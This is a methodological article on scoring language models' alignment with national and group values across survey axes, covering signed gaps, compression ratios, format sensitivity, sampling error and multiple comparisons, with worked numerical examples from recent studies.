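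People's ratings of models' replies are a cheaper source of situational data, but they mostly reflect helpfulness and factual accuracy rather than values. Re3Culture examined feedback from 200 users of PRISM, a collection of rated conversations with language models, keeping only conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the users' explanations cited agreement with their values, against 55.7% for helpfulness and 29.5% for factual accuracy. A model could therefore get high ratings from a country's users by being helpful, even if it misjudged their values.

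### Regions, countries or people within them

Large regions have the most data but combine countries whose errors may be in opposite directions. Most studies use countries instead. Values researchers have long argued over whether nationality is the best way to divide people. Wightman and colleagues cite Fischer and Schwartz (2011), who hold that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues (2021), who defend nations as powerful cultural units.

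Wightman and colleagues applied this argument to language models in August 2026. They used the eleventh wave of the European Social Survey, which covered 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024, with national samples ranging from 685 people in Cyprus to 2,865 in Italy. They put the survey's value questions to ten models: two from OpenAI's GPT series, three Claude models, two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and three from the French company Mistral (one Mistral model counts twice because it was tested at two reasoning settings). The prompts were in English and named no country or persona, so the answers are the models' defaults. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer.

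Each respondent gets a score for each question:

score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / R

where R is the number of answer options. The average over the questions is that person's alignment with the model, and the average over a group is the group's. If R is 5, opposite ends of the scale differ by 4, so the lowest possible score is 0.2. The formula that Santurkar and colleagues use divides by one less than the number of options and can reach 0, so scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

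On the questions that all the models answered, overall scores ran from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7, whose liking for middle options may have helped. The differences between groups, averaged over the ten models, were smaller:

| Better-matched group | Worse-matched group | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.0896 |
| Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
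| People most comfortable on their household income | People struggling most on it | 0.0385 |
| Women | Men | 0.0095 |

On a five-option question, the difference between Sweden and Bulgaria is a little under half an option. Scandinavian and central European countries generally matched best, and some Balkan and Baltic countries matched worst. Better-educated people also matched better. When the researchers resampled the models' answers along with the respondents, overall scores shifted but the differences between groups remained.

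The religion gap may well be concentrated in a few subjects. Wightman and colleagues suggest that it could come from questions about gender equality and gay rights, on which most models either refuse to answer or support equal rights. Confirming this would require separate scores by topic, because a score averaged over every question cannot show whether the models misjudge religious Europeans in general or mainly on these subjects.

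Countries' scores might also differ only because their demographics do. If Bulgaria had more people on low incomes and fewer Protestants than Sweden, those traits alone could explain its lower score. To test this, the researchers reweighted each national sample to resemble the pooled sample on 15 traits, including age, education, income and religion. This gave more weight to people untypical of their own country. The standard deviation of the country averages fell only slightly. The largest drop was for Mistral Large, from 0.0168 to 0.0143, and the smallest was for DeepSeek V4, from 0.0231 to 0.0228.

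This is good evidence that the mix of people does not account for most of the difference between countries. However, reweighting left noticeable imbalances in religious denomination, the trait with the widest gap, because a country with very few Protestants doesn't have enough of them to make up the shortfall. Religion could therefore explain somewhat more of the difference than the test suggests.

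Country and personal traits each explain part of the variation between individuals. On the full set of questions, country alone accounted for between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation, at least as much as all 15 traits together. Country and traits combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, so for every model, more than half of the variation was between people whom these categories don't distinguish.

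For six models, country explains much less on Schwartz's 21 questions, both in absolute terms and relative to the personal traits. Country still explained far more than the traits only for Claude Opus 4.6. Schwartz's questions describe general aims, such as being rich or helping others, while Wightman and colleagues think the survey's more topical questions may partly capture a country's politics and media. Leaving out the topical questions has a drawback, however, because two people with the same abstract values can disagree completely on practical matters.

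Re3Culture found a similar pattern in Asia. On the Schwartz questionnaire, the average distance between demographic groups within a community was 0.306, close to the 0.354 between communities. Small subgroups differ partly by chance, but random samples of a community were closer to its overall profile than demographic subgroups were. When models were prompted to represent a community, their answers were generally closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older people. In Singapore, their answers were closer to those of the Chinese, Indian and Malay groups than to those of smaller groups, such as Eurasians. A good score for Singapore could therefore hide a poor one for older or Eurasian Singaporeans.

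Dividing people into smaller groups helps only if each group still has enough respondents. Suppose that people's positions on an axis from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.25. With a random sample of 1,000, the average has a 95% margin of error of about 0.016. With a sample of 30, the margin is 0.09, large enough that a moderate gap could be missed or could appear by chance. Wightman and colleagues leave blank any combination of country and subgroup with fewer than 30 respondents.

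DiverValue-Bench, the personalisation benchmark whose result for Honduras may describe one person, shows what can happen without such a limit. Success rates across its five models ranged from 82.9% to 94.9% for users born in Portugal and from 72.5% to 98.0% for those born in Indonesia, but from 0% to 44.4% for Kenya and from 5.6% to 27.8% for Brazil. The benchmark has an average of 19 users per country or region, but Liang and colleagues don't give the number for each. Among East Asian users, all five models scored 0% for people aged 65 or over, for the widowed and for the divorced or separated. These groups could be the same few people.

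Country of birth is also an imprecise indicator of culture in this data. The users come from PRISM, whose participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38. Someone born in Honduras may have spent most of their life elsewhere. Re3Culture avoided this problem by considering residence, language, family background and self-described identity together before accepting a participant.

### Choosing according to use

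The intended use of the score should settle all three choices. The axes should be as narrow as the subjects at stake, the questions should resemble what people will ask the model, and the groups should be the smallest ones affected for which there are enough respondents. For three common uses, this gives:

| Use of the score | Axes | Questions | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing models worldwide | The two WVS axes, with each question's gap published | The survey's own questions | Countries, equally weighted |
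| Simulating survey respondents | The topics of the planned survey | Questions as close as possible to the planned ones | The country and every subgroup the results will describe |
| Giving advice to users in one country | The values that the advice involves, such as tradition or independence | Situations that local people find realistic | Likely users, split by age, religion or income where possible |

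When a group has too few respondents, it is better to merge it with a similar group and report the merger than to publish a score that may be based on one person's answers.

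## Scoring each axis separately

After choosing its axes, questions and groups, a study needs a way to place a model on each axis. Daryani and colleagues published a clear example in September 2026. They used the ten standard WVS indicators to compare four models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with people in 40 countries. They scored the survey data and the models' answers with the same arithmetic, so any difference in the resulting positions comes from the answers, not the scoring.

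### From a prompt to a signed gap

The prompt asks the model to estimate how members of a population, such as adults living in Argentina, would answer a survey question. The model returns a probability for each option. For the question about signing a petition, it might give 30% to "have done", 40% to "might do" and 30% to "would never do".

Two of the indicators need a different format. Respondents choose up to five qualities that children should learn, so each choice leaves fewer for the other qualities. The model therefore gets the whole list and estimates what percentage of people would name each quality. For the question about the country's aims, it gives a probability for each of the 12 possible pairs of first and second choices.

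A researcher could instead ask for a single answer many times and count the results, or read the probabilities that the model assigns to the option numbers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, reject using these probabilities because they are poorly calibrated and unavailable for some models. Like Daryani and colleagues, they rely on a 2025 comparison by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, in which stated percentages matched human opinion best. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found stated percentages more accurate than repeated sampling for most general-purpose models, but not for models built to imitate human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second with repeated sampling and last with stated percentages.

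A model doesn't state exactly the same percentages every time, so Daryani and colleagues repeat each request ten times and average the results. They then take the expected value, which is the average answer that the percentages imply:

expected answer = sum of (each option's number × its probability)

With the options numbered 1 to 3, the petition answers above have an average of 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 2.0. Like any average, this does not show how divided people are.

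The next step puts questions with different scales on a common one:

standardised score = (expected answer − survey mean) / survey standard deviation

Researchers calculate the mean and standard deviation from all the survey's respondents together, and they need to use these same values to standardise the models' answers. If they used each model's own mean and standard deviation instead, every model would have an average of zero and the same spread. This would hide two of the errors they are looking for, which are differences from the respondents in average and in spread.

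Some scores then need their signs reversed so that a higher score always means more secular or more self-expressive. For example, a high score on the petition question means "would never do", a survival answer, while a high score on the homosexuality question means "always justifiable", a self-expression answer. The model's position on an axis is the unweighted average of its component scores, and subtracting the survey's position gives the signed gap.

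The table below takes an imaginary country through these steps on the survival–self-expression axis. All the numbers are invented.

| Component | Model's expected answer | Survey mean | Survey standard deviation | Model's score, sign adjusted | People's score, sign adjusted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a petition (1–3) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.40 |
| Homosexuality (1–10) | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
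| Trust in other people (1–2) | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Post-materialist index (1–3) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Happiness (1–4) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | +0.25 | +0.45 | −0.20 |
| Average | | | | +0.16 | +0.06 | +0.10 |

The model places the country 0.10 too far toward self-expression. Suppose the same steps put the model at −0.30 on the traditional–secular axis and the country's people at −0.25, a gap of −0.05. The map distance is then √(0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.11.

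In this example, the errors on petitions and homosexuality are four times the size of the gap on the axis, because the error on happiness partly offsets them. Something similar seems to happen in the real data. On average, the models that Daryani and colleagues tested rated homosexuality as more justifiable than the survey's respondents did (4.32 against 3.58), and portrayed people as more willing to sign petitions but less happy. They also underestimated how often people name independence, determination, religious faith and obedience as qualities to encourage in children. The first two count as secular and the last two as traditional, so these errors almost cancel out on the traditional-secular axis. The comparison is rough because the survey figures pool interviews going back to 1999.

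*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) uses the method of Tao and colleagues instead of plain averages. This method gives each of the ten answers a weight on both axes and then rescales the map with a formula, so a wrong answer about God can also shift the model on the survival–self-expression axis. The studies also use different units, so the distances that Daryani and colleagues report cannot be compared with the mean distance of 1.57 that Tao and colleagues found for GPT-4o, or with the shift of up to 2.4 units that Nguyen and Ahmad produced by changing only the tone of the prompt.

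### Four measures of error on an axis

Let m be the model's position on one axis for a given country, and h the position of the country's people. Three measures apply to a single country, and the fourth needs a whole set of countries:

signed gap = m − h

absolute gap = |m − h|

squared error = (m − h)²

compression ratio = standard deviation of m across countries / standard deviation of h across countries

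The signed gap answers the question of which way the model is wrong, and the absolute gap answers how far off it is.

Squared error helps show whether a model makes large mistakes. Gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 have the same average as two gaps of 0.2, but their mean squared error is 0.05 instead of 0.04. The square root of the mean squared error is in the same units as the axis, so it is easier to interpret.

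The compression ratio compares how widely the model spaces countries with how widely the survey does. A ratio of 1 means the spread is the same, a lower ratio means the model makes countries too similar, and a higher one means it exaggerates their differences. The ratio doesn't show whether each country is in the right place, so a model that swapped the positions of Sweden and Jordan but otherwise matched the survey would still have a ratio of 1.

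To detect that kind of error, researchers need the correlation between the model's positions and the survey's. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) report both measures in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They asked four models how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios, each combining a behaviour, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, with a situation. The compression ratios averaged between 0.43 and 0.49, so the models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as people's actual views did. The correlations averaged only 0.23 to 0.33. Rescaling the estimates to the right spread would not have made them accurate, because for many scenarios the models were also wrong about which societies were more accepting.

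Sampling error can make a model look more compressed than it is. Small samples scatter the survey averages, which makes societies appear to differ more than they do. Half of the averages that Eriksson and colleagues used were based on 54 ratings or fewer. Correcting for this raised the ratios only slightly, to between 0.47 and 0.54.

A high correlation doesn't show that a model is accurate either. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared simulated and real averages in the 27 EU countries and found correlations of 0.63 to 0.70 for Claude on three outcomes, but it warns against mistaking these correlations for overall calibration. A model that overestimated every country's secularism by the same amount would still have a perfect correlation.

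Squared error connects all of these measures. If s and t are the standard deviations of the model's and the survey's positions across countries, and r is the correlation between the positions, then

mean squared error = (mean signed gap)² + (s − t)² + 2st(1 − r)

The first term is the model's overall lean, the second is the error from spacing countries too closely or too widely, and the third is the error from getting the pattern of differences wrong. Two models with equally large errors on an axis can therefore have different faults.

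### What naming a country changes

In the test by Daryani and colleagues, prompts that named a country gave mean map distances from 0.153 for Gemini to 0.238 for Qwen, with Claude at 0.177 and GPT-5.5 at 0.193. When the prompt asked only about "a population of adults", the distances were between 0.49 and 0.62. Adding the survey year to the country's name made almost no further difference.

The models' distances when no country is named are an easy baseline to beat. The average country lies 0.40 from the centre of the map, so placing every country at the centre would have been more accurate than any model was without a country name. Compared with that guess, answers prompted with a country name had about 62% less error for Gemini and 40% less for Qwen.

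An average of neighbouring countries is a harder baseline to beat. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested two open-weight models on 42 questions from the European Social Survey. The average of each country's neighbours came closer to that country's real answers than the models did. Researchers who want to show that a model's answers reflect a particular country, and not just its region, should include this comparison.

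For some countries, naming the country hardly changed the estimate. Qwen's estimate for Taiwan was only 0.054 from its estimate for an unnamed population, but 0.318 from Taiwan's surveyed position. A small change is fine when the default estimate is already close to a country's surveyed position, but it wasn't close for Taiwan.

The opposite can also happen, with a large change that brings little improvement. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, therefore measure the size of the change separately from the progress it makes. On a single axis, progress is

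progress = |h − position without the country| − |h − position with it|

which is negative if naming the country makes the match worse. They asked four models 101 WVS questions for 13 combinations of country and language, and compared three ways of naming the country. Averaged over the questions, with distances running from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's results were:

| Wording of the prompt | Change in the answers | Progress toward the survey |
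|---|---|---|
| The user mentions being from the country | 0.166 | 0.007 |
| The model should answer as if from the country | 0.193 | 0.031 |
| The model should predict how someone from the country would answer | 0.261 | 0.073 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and about as well as role play for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Daryani and colleagues also used prompts that ask for predictions, so their results may overstate how well a model performs when users only mention where they live.

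Progress also varied widely between axes. Wedgwood and colleagues sorted most of their questions into ten axes, and with the prediction prompt all four models improved most on religiosity, where GPT-5.4's progress was 0.384 and Qwen's was 0.360. On support for redistribution and state responsibility, GPT-5.4 improved by 0.165, but Claude got worse by 0.037. Trust in institutions remained difficult. GPT-5.4 portrayed Indians as much more trusting than they are and missed the unusually high trust that people in China report.

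A model whose default answers are far from a country's position has more room to improve, so the remaining gap is a better guide to accuracy than the amount of progress. The difference in starting points helps explain why the models improved most on countries such as Jordan and least on Britain, Canada and the United States. With the prediction prompt, Qwen's answers for those three countries moved away from the survey on average.

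Translating the prompt can also help, although Durmus and colleagues got a discouraging result from one older model. Liu and colleagues scored eight models by comparing whole distributions of answers, where 1 is a perfect match. For China, the average score rose from 0.812 to 0.836 when the English prompt named the country, and to 0.859 when the prompt was also in Chinese. For GPT-5, translating the prompt that named the country raised the score only from 0.895 to 0.898, so the benefit may shrink as models improve.

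When the prompt named no country, GPT-5 also had the highest average score across all countries, at 0.862. Liu and colleagues' measure keeps information about divided populations that an expected value discards. But it has no sign, so even calculating it separately for each axis would not show whether a model portrays a country as too traditional or too secular.

### Lean and compression on each axis

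The separate scores that Daryani and colleagues report reveal differences that the map distances do not:

| Model | Mean signed gap, traditional–secular | Mean signed gap, survival–self-expression | Compression ratio, traditional–secular | Compression ratio, survival–self-expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −0.047 | 0.000 | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.049 | +0.043 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
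| GPT-5.5 | −0.046 | +0.085 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.067 | +0.118 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

On average, Qwen is the only model that portrays countries as more secular than they are. The other three portray them as slightly too traditional, though Claude and GPT-5.5, like Qwen, overstate how much countries value self-expression. Current models therefore don't simply present the world as more liberal than it is.

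The leans toward tradition are small, and the evidence for Claude's is weak. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.098 to −0.001, and includes zero when the prompt also names the year. With the year named, Claude's compression on the survival–self-expression axis is also within the margin of error. Its compression on the traditional–secular axis remains clear, with a ratio of 0.65 whether or not the prompt names the year, far below that of any other model.

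Gemini's average of 0.000 on the survival–self-expression axis hides errors in both directions, and its confidence interval gives a rough idea of their size. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the 40 gaps divided by √40. Gemini's interval runs from −0.029 to 0.031, so

standard deviation of the gaps ≈ 0.060 / 3.92 × √40 ≈ 0.10

If the gaps follow a bell curve, Gemini misplaces about a third of the countries by more than 0.10 in either direction. A gap of 0.10 is about 30% of the standard deviation between countries on this axis (0.338).

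The same calculation for every model, with the lean added back in, gives a typical error for each axis (the square root of the mean squared error):

| Model | Typical error, traditional–secular | Typical error, survival–self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.17 | 0.20 |

By these estimates, the models are about equally accurate on the traditional–secular axis, so the ranking by map distance comes mostly from differences on the survival–self-expression axis. Someone choosing a model for questions about religion and authority would learn little from that ranking.

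Claude and Gemini also have similar errors on the traditional–secular axis, but for different reasons. Splitting the squared error by the formula given earlier suggests that compression accounts for about half of Claude's error but only about 4% of Gemini's. Most of Gemini's error comes from the pattern, meaning that it portrays some countries as too secular relative to others. Claude's mistakes are more predictable because it tends to pull countries toward the middle.

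### Differences between countries and over time

Accuracy varies more between countries than between models. Averaged over the four models, the map distance runs from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. The five worst also include Egypt and, at 0.31 to 0.35, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. Daryani and colleagues point out that most of these East and Southeast Asian countries have languages with plenty of text online, so a shortage of training data probably doesn't fully explain the poor results.

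These are still distances, so they do not show what the models get wrong about Thailand. A region-by-axis table would instead give each country's two signed gaps and note any missing questions. Egypt's error of 0.30, for example, does not reflect views on the importance of God, abortion or homosexuality, because Egypt's position on the map leaves out those three questions.

Separate scores also matter when measuring how well models track change. In six of the 40 countries (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe), values moved in one direction and then turned back. Daryani and colleagues asked the models about each survey year and compared the movement in their answers around the turning point with the real movement. Claude's median was 56% of the real distance, but it reproduced 92% of the movement on the traditional–secular axis and only 32% on the survival–self-expression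 axis. Gemini was weaker on the first axis than on the second (27% against 55%), GPT-5.5 was less uneven (33% against 48%), and Qwen was almost equal on both.

These shares are rough because they cover only six countries. They also measure how far a model moved a country, not whether it moved it the right way. Claude made a sharp turn at the right time for three countries, but for Zimbabwe it covered 19% of the real distance. Japan was the only country where it both turned sharply and covered at least half of the distance.

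Claude's 0.92 is on the axis where it most compresses the differences between countries. A model can therefore understate how much countries differ on an axis and still come close to the amount of change within them over time, so a compression ratio from a single year can't replace a test of that change.

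## Checking that a gap is not produced by the test

A large gap in one cell of a region-by-axis table may come from the way a researcher ran the test, not from the model's picture of the region. A small gap can mislead too, if the model gives every region the same answer. These checks help to find such cases:

| Check | Symptom of a misleading result |
|---|---|
| Reverse the options, change the answer type and reword the prompt | The gap shrinks, grows or changes sign |
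| Compare the model with a constant answer | The model does no better than the same middling answer for every region |
| Resample the respondents, the model's runs and the wordings | The interval around the gap includes zero |
| Count the cells tested | The table has about as many significant gaps as chance would produce |
| Count the refusals in each cell | The gap depends on a few replies or on a filled-in value |
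| Change the prompt language | The gap appears in only one language |
| Compare the gap with the region's recent trend | The gap is no larger than the likely change since the survey |

### Question format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the strongest grounds for scepticism in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 four-option questions from Durmus and colleagues' collection. They varied two things that should not matter, the order of the options and whether the model replied with an option's number or its full text. For example, the options for a question about the importance of religion ran either from "very important" to "not at all important" or the other way.

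On a 0-to-1 answer scale, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. A model that favours the first option would look devout when the religious answer comes first and irreligious when the secular one does. The order of the options would then produce a gap on the traditional–secular axis that has nothing to do with religion.

Option order can also create a difference between regions. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) reversed the options on the ten questions behind the WVS map. In the usual order, GPT-4o exactly matched the survey on 80% of the questions when it answered as a Bangladeshi and on 50% when it answered as a German. In reverse order, it scored 40% for both. A researcher using only the usual order would have concluded that GPT-4o represents Bangladesh much better than Germany. Part of the drop for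 Bangladesh may be chance, though, because it amounts to only four answers and the models' settings allowed some randomness.

A format effect is especially awkward for a region-by-axis table when it differs between axes. Khan and colleagues found such effects in a simulated hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in opposing tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters on scales that the researchers converted to run from −1 to 1. These were the largest and smallest effects of each change in the method:

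| Change | Largest effect | Smallest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for reasons before the rating | 0.770 (long-term orientation) | 0.015 (power distance) |
| Changing the model's role, such as from hiring manager to job applicant | 0.367 (long-term orientation) | 0.064 (indulgence) |
| Comparing two letters instead of rating each separately | 0.168 (indulgence) | 0.025 (power distance) |
| Using four, five or six options | 0.088 (indulgence) | 0.031 (masculinity) |

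A model could appear to have a gap only on long-term orientation because the researcher asked it to explain its ratings. But some changes to the test are less trivial than reversing a list. For example, a job applicant and a hiring manager could reasonably prefer different letters.

Asking for percentages instead of a single answer may make results steadier. Liu and colleagues asked models to state a percentage for each option, then shuffled the options, cut the number of examples in the prompt from five to three, and changed the percentages in those examples. Across eight models, the correlation between countries' alignment scores before and after these changes ranged from 0.966 to 0.998. This correlation is between countries' overall scores, although Daryani and colleagues cite it as one between the stated distributions.

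This is good evidence that, with stated percentages, the order of the options barely affects which countries a model matches best. It is much weaker evidence about any one cell. Each score averages 144 questions, so changes in opposite directions can cancel, and a correlation isn't affected by a shift that changes every country's score equally. The default prompts also didn't name a country, so all the scores for a model compare one set of answers with different populations. Countries near the world average will score well against almost any middling set of answers, which keeps the correlation high even if the answers change.

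Liu and colleagues did not reword the questions or change the tone of the prompt, and both can matter. Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much with a ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across wordings) / spread between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, meaning the noise was larger than the typical difference between models. Among questions on the traditional–secular axis, the median ranged from 0 for the autonomy index to 1.38 for abortion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

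Because the denominator is the spread between models, the ratio shows whether a test can distinguish between models, not whether a model's gap from a country's people is real. A low ratio doesn't imply accuracy either, since the two steadiest models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-3B, were also the most traditional and the most secular of the ten that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map.

The most direct check for a region-by-axis table is to recalculate every cell with the options reversed and with several wordings chosen in advance. A gap that stays between 0.33 and 0.42 across these versions does not come from the format, but the format may well explain one that ranges from −0.05 to 0.40.

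### Untested axes and single answers

Khan and colleagues also examined whether a few value dimensions can stand in for the rest. They used k-means clustering, which puts countries with similar scores into the same group, to sort 65 countries by all six Hofstede dimensions. Then they sorted them again using every smaller set of dimensions and compared the results with the adjusted Rand index. This index takes each of the 2,080 possible pairs of countries and checks whether the two groupings agree on keeping the pair together or apart. It then corrects for luck:

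adjusted Rand index = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (maximum agreement − agreement expected by chance)

The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With few dimensions, it was close to what random grouping would give. It rose above 0.8 as the sets approached all six dimensions, partly because sets that large contain most of the data behind the full grouping.

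The real survey data gave the same pattern as the models' answers, probably because Hofstede's dimensions measure different things and not because of a defect in language models. A serious limit of the design is that each of the five models answered for only 13 of the 65 countries, to save computing. Two countries could therefore end up in different groups because different models had answered for them.

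The test also groups countries by their positions, not by the models' errors. Even a model that placed every country perfectly would get a low index from a few dimensions, as the survey data do. The result is a good reason not to guess a model's position on an untested axis, but it doesn't measure how often a model matches a country on one axis and misses it on another.

In a third experiment, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as a typical person from each of 15 countries. On average, a model's answers were 6.14 times as far from a country's answers as two countries' answers were from each other. A prompt that software had optimised using real survey answers as examples reduced this ratio to 1.94. Even then, another country's survey results would usually have been a better guide than the model.

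The comparison probably makes the models look worse than they are. Each model picked one option per question, while a country's answer summarises many people's. If that summary is an average and half the country chose option 2 and half option 3, any single choice misses by at least half an option, even if the model knows about the split. Daryani and colleagues used newer models, had them state percentages, and found that naming the country helped a great deal. Khan and colleagues say that their results do not make cultural evaluations fundamentally invalid, and recommend that researchers register their methods before running a test.

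### Midpoint answers

Averaging over both orders of the options is not enough to remove the effect of a preference for the first one, because the result can look like a moderate opinion. On a four-option question, a model that always picks the first option is at one end of the scale in one order and at the other end in the reverse order, so its average is exactly in the middle.

Middling answers tend to score well because the midpoint is at most half the scale away from anyone, while an extreme answer can miss by the whole scale. Suppose the people of five regions are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 on an axis from 0 to 1. A model that answers 0.5 for every region has an average absolute gap of 0.16. A model that gets all the differences between regions right but places each region 0.2 too high has an average gap of 0.20. The first model scores better even though its answers don't vary by region,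 which its compression ratio of 0 would show.

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked five American and five Chinese models to answer Hofstede's questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries. Averaged over the models, the scores for all 20 countries were close together and near the middle of almost every dimension. India appeared to be the best-matched country only because its real scores are close to the global average.

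To correct for this, they proposed a deviation ratio, with both distances averaged over the six dimensions:

deviation ratio = country's distance from the global average / model's distance from the country

A model that gave the global average for every country would always score 1, so only a ratio above 1 is evidence that a model captures something specific to the country. The ratio was 1.99 for the United States and between 1.02 and 1.13 for Germany, Japan, India and Spain. For the other 15 countries it was below 1, with Bangladesh lowest at 0.59, which means the global average would have been more accurate than the models for all 15.

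The ratio also reordered the models ranked fourth to ninth, while the top three, led by the small Chinese model GLM-4, kept their places. The ratio cannot reorder models within any one country, because its numerator is the same for every model. The overall ranking changes because accuracy on unusual countries counts for more.

That reasoning follows Sukiennik and colleagues' equation, but their text describes the numerator as the model's distance from the global average. Under that definition, a model could raise its ratio by moving away from the average in the wrong direction. The equation is safer, although it still combines six dimensions into one number. The equivalent for a region-by-axis table is to show the gap each cell would have if the model had given the global average.

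The same comparison works for default answers. Liu and colleagues compared eight models with the average distribution of human answers worldwide. Three of the models, including DeepSeek-V3, matched no country better than that average did.

The scoring may explain some of the models' placement near the middle of the scale. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which tested ten models on 63 questions, also found fairly neutral answers on most topics. However, it warns that Hofstede's published scores include unreported constants, so absolute scores cannot be compared. Sukiennik and colleagues rescaled the models' scores to a range of 0 to 100. The formula given earlier allows power distance scores from −240 to 240. If the rescaling used that whole range, it would have shrunk a 50-point difference between two countries to about 10 points.

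An average can also fall in the middle of the scale when none of the individual answers do. When the prompt didn't tell GPT-4 to answer as a human, it sometimes rated leisure time "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", the latter with the explanation that an AI has no need for leisure. *LLMs and Cultural Values* therefore leaves prompts without that instruction out of most of its analysis.

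A neutral answer may also be the right one. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two people from different countries it would prefer to save. GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time that option was available, for all pairs of 11 countries. Without that option, it favored some countries over others, much as in an earlier forced-choice study by Mazeika and colleagues. A fair comparison with survey respondents uses the same answer format they had.

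### Sampling error and many comparisons

A gap that passes these checks may still be due to chance. To calculate a bootstrap interval for a cell, the researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the region's respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the gap. After perhaps 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The researcher should also resample the model's runs and the prompt wordings, since both add error.

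Testing more cells also tends to produce more false alarms. At the 5% level, a cell with no real gap has a 5% chance of showing one. A table with eight regions and two axes has 16 cells, so if none had a real gap, it would still show 0.8 false alarms on average. Sukiennik and colleagues used 20 countries and six dimensions, which make 120 cells, so the average would be six false alarms. If the cells were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 56% for the smaller table and over 99% for the larger.

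Cells are rarely independent, because they share questions and prompts. This dependence doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but it tends to make them occur together, so a whole column may look wrong at once.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of cells. Each cell's interval then extends 2.95 standard errors to either side for 16 cells and 3.53 for 120, instead of the usual 1.96. These wider intervals make real gaps easier to miss. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the researcher reports.

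Partial pooling deals with a related problem, which is that the largest gaps in a noisy table are usually overestimates. It draws each cell toward the average for its axis, and draws noisy cells further:

pooled gap = average gap + w × (cell's gap − average gap)

w = (true spread)² / ((true spread)² + (standard error)²)

The true spread is the standard deviation of the real gaps between regions. Researchers estimate it by subtracting the variance due to noise from the variance of the measured gaps.

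Suppose a model has a measured gap of 0.15 in both region P, with 1,000 respondents, and region Q, with 25. If people's positions have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error from sampling is 0.008 for P and 0.05 for Q. Let changes in wording add an independent error of 0.03 to each. The square root of the sum of the squares gives a total of about 0.03 for P and 0.06 for Q. If the average gap on the axis is 0.05 and the true spread is 0.06, the results are:

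| | Region P | Region Q |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Standard error | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 95% interval | 0.09 to 0.21 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Interval corrected for 16 cells | 0.06 to 0.24 | −0.03 to 0.33 |
| Weight on the cell's own gap (w) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Pooled gap | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Both gaps pass the ordinary test, but only the gap for P still passes after the correction. Almost all the uncertainty about P comes from the wording, so interviewing more people there would hardly reduce it, but trying more wordings would.

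Partial pooling could shrink a real gap that affects only one small region, so researchers should publish the original gaps beside the pooled ones. They should also pool regions only within an axis, because pulling a gap on religion toward a gap on tolerance would hide the differences between axes that separate scores are meant to show.

The same technique can be used to compare models. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) used a regression that gives each model its own baseline but draws the baselines toward a common mean. They had good reason to expect noise, since resampled answers from real survey respondents correlated at between 0.66 and 0.84, depending on the country, and the models' answers to repeated questions were less consistent.

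### Refusals

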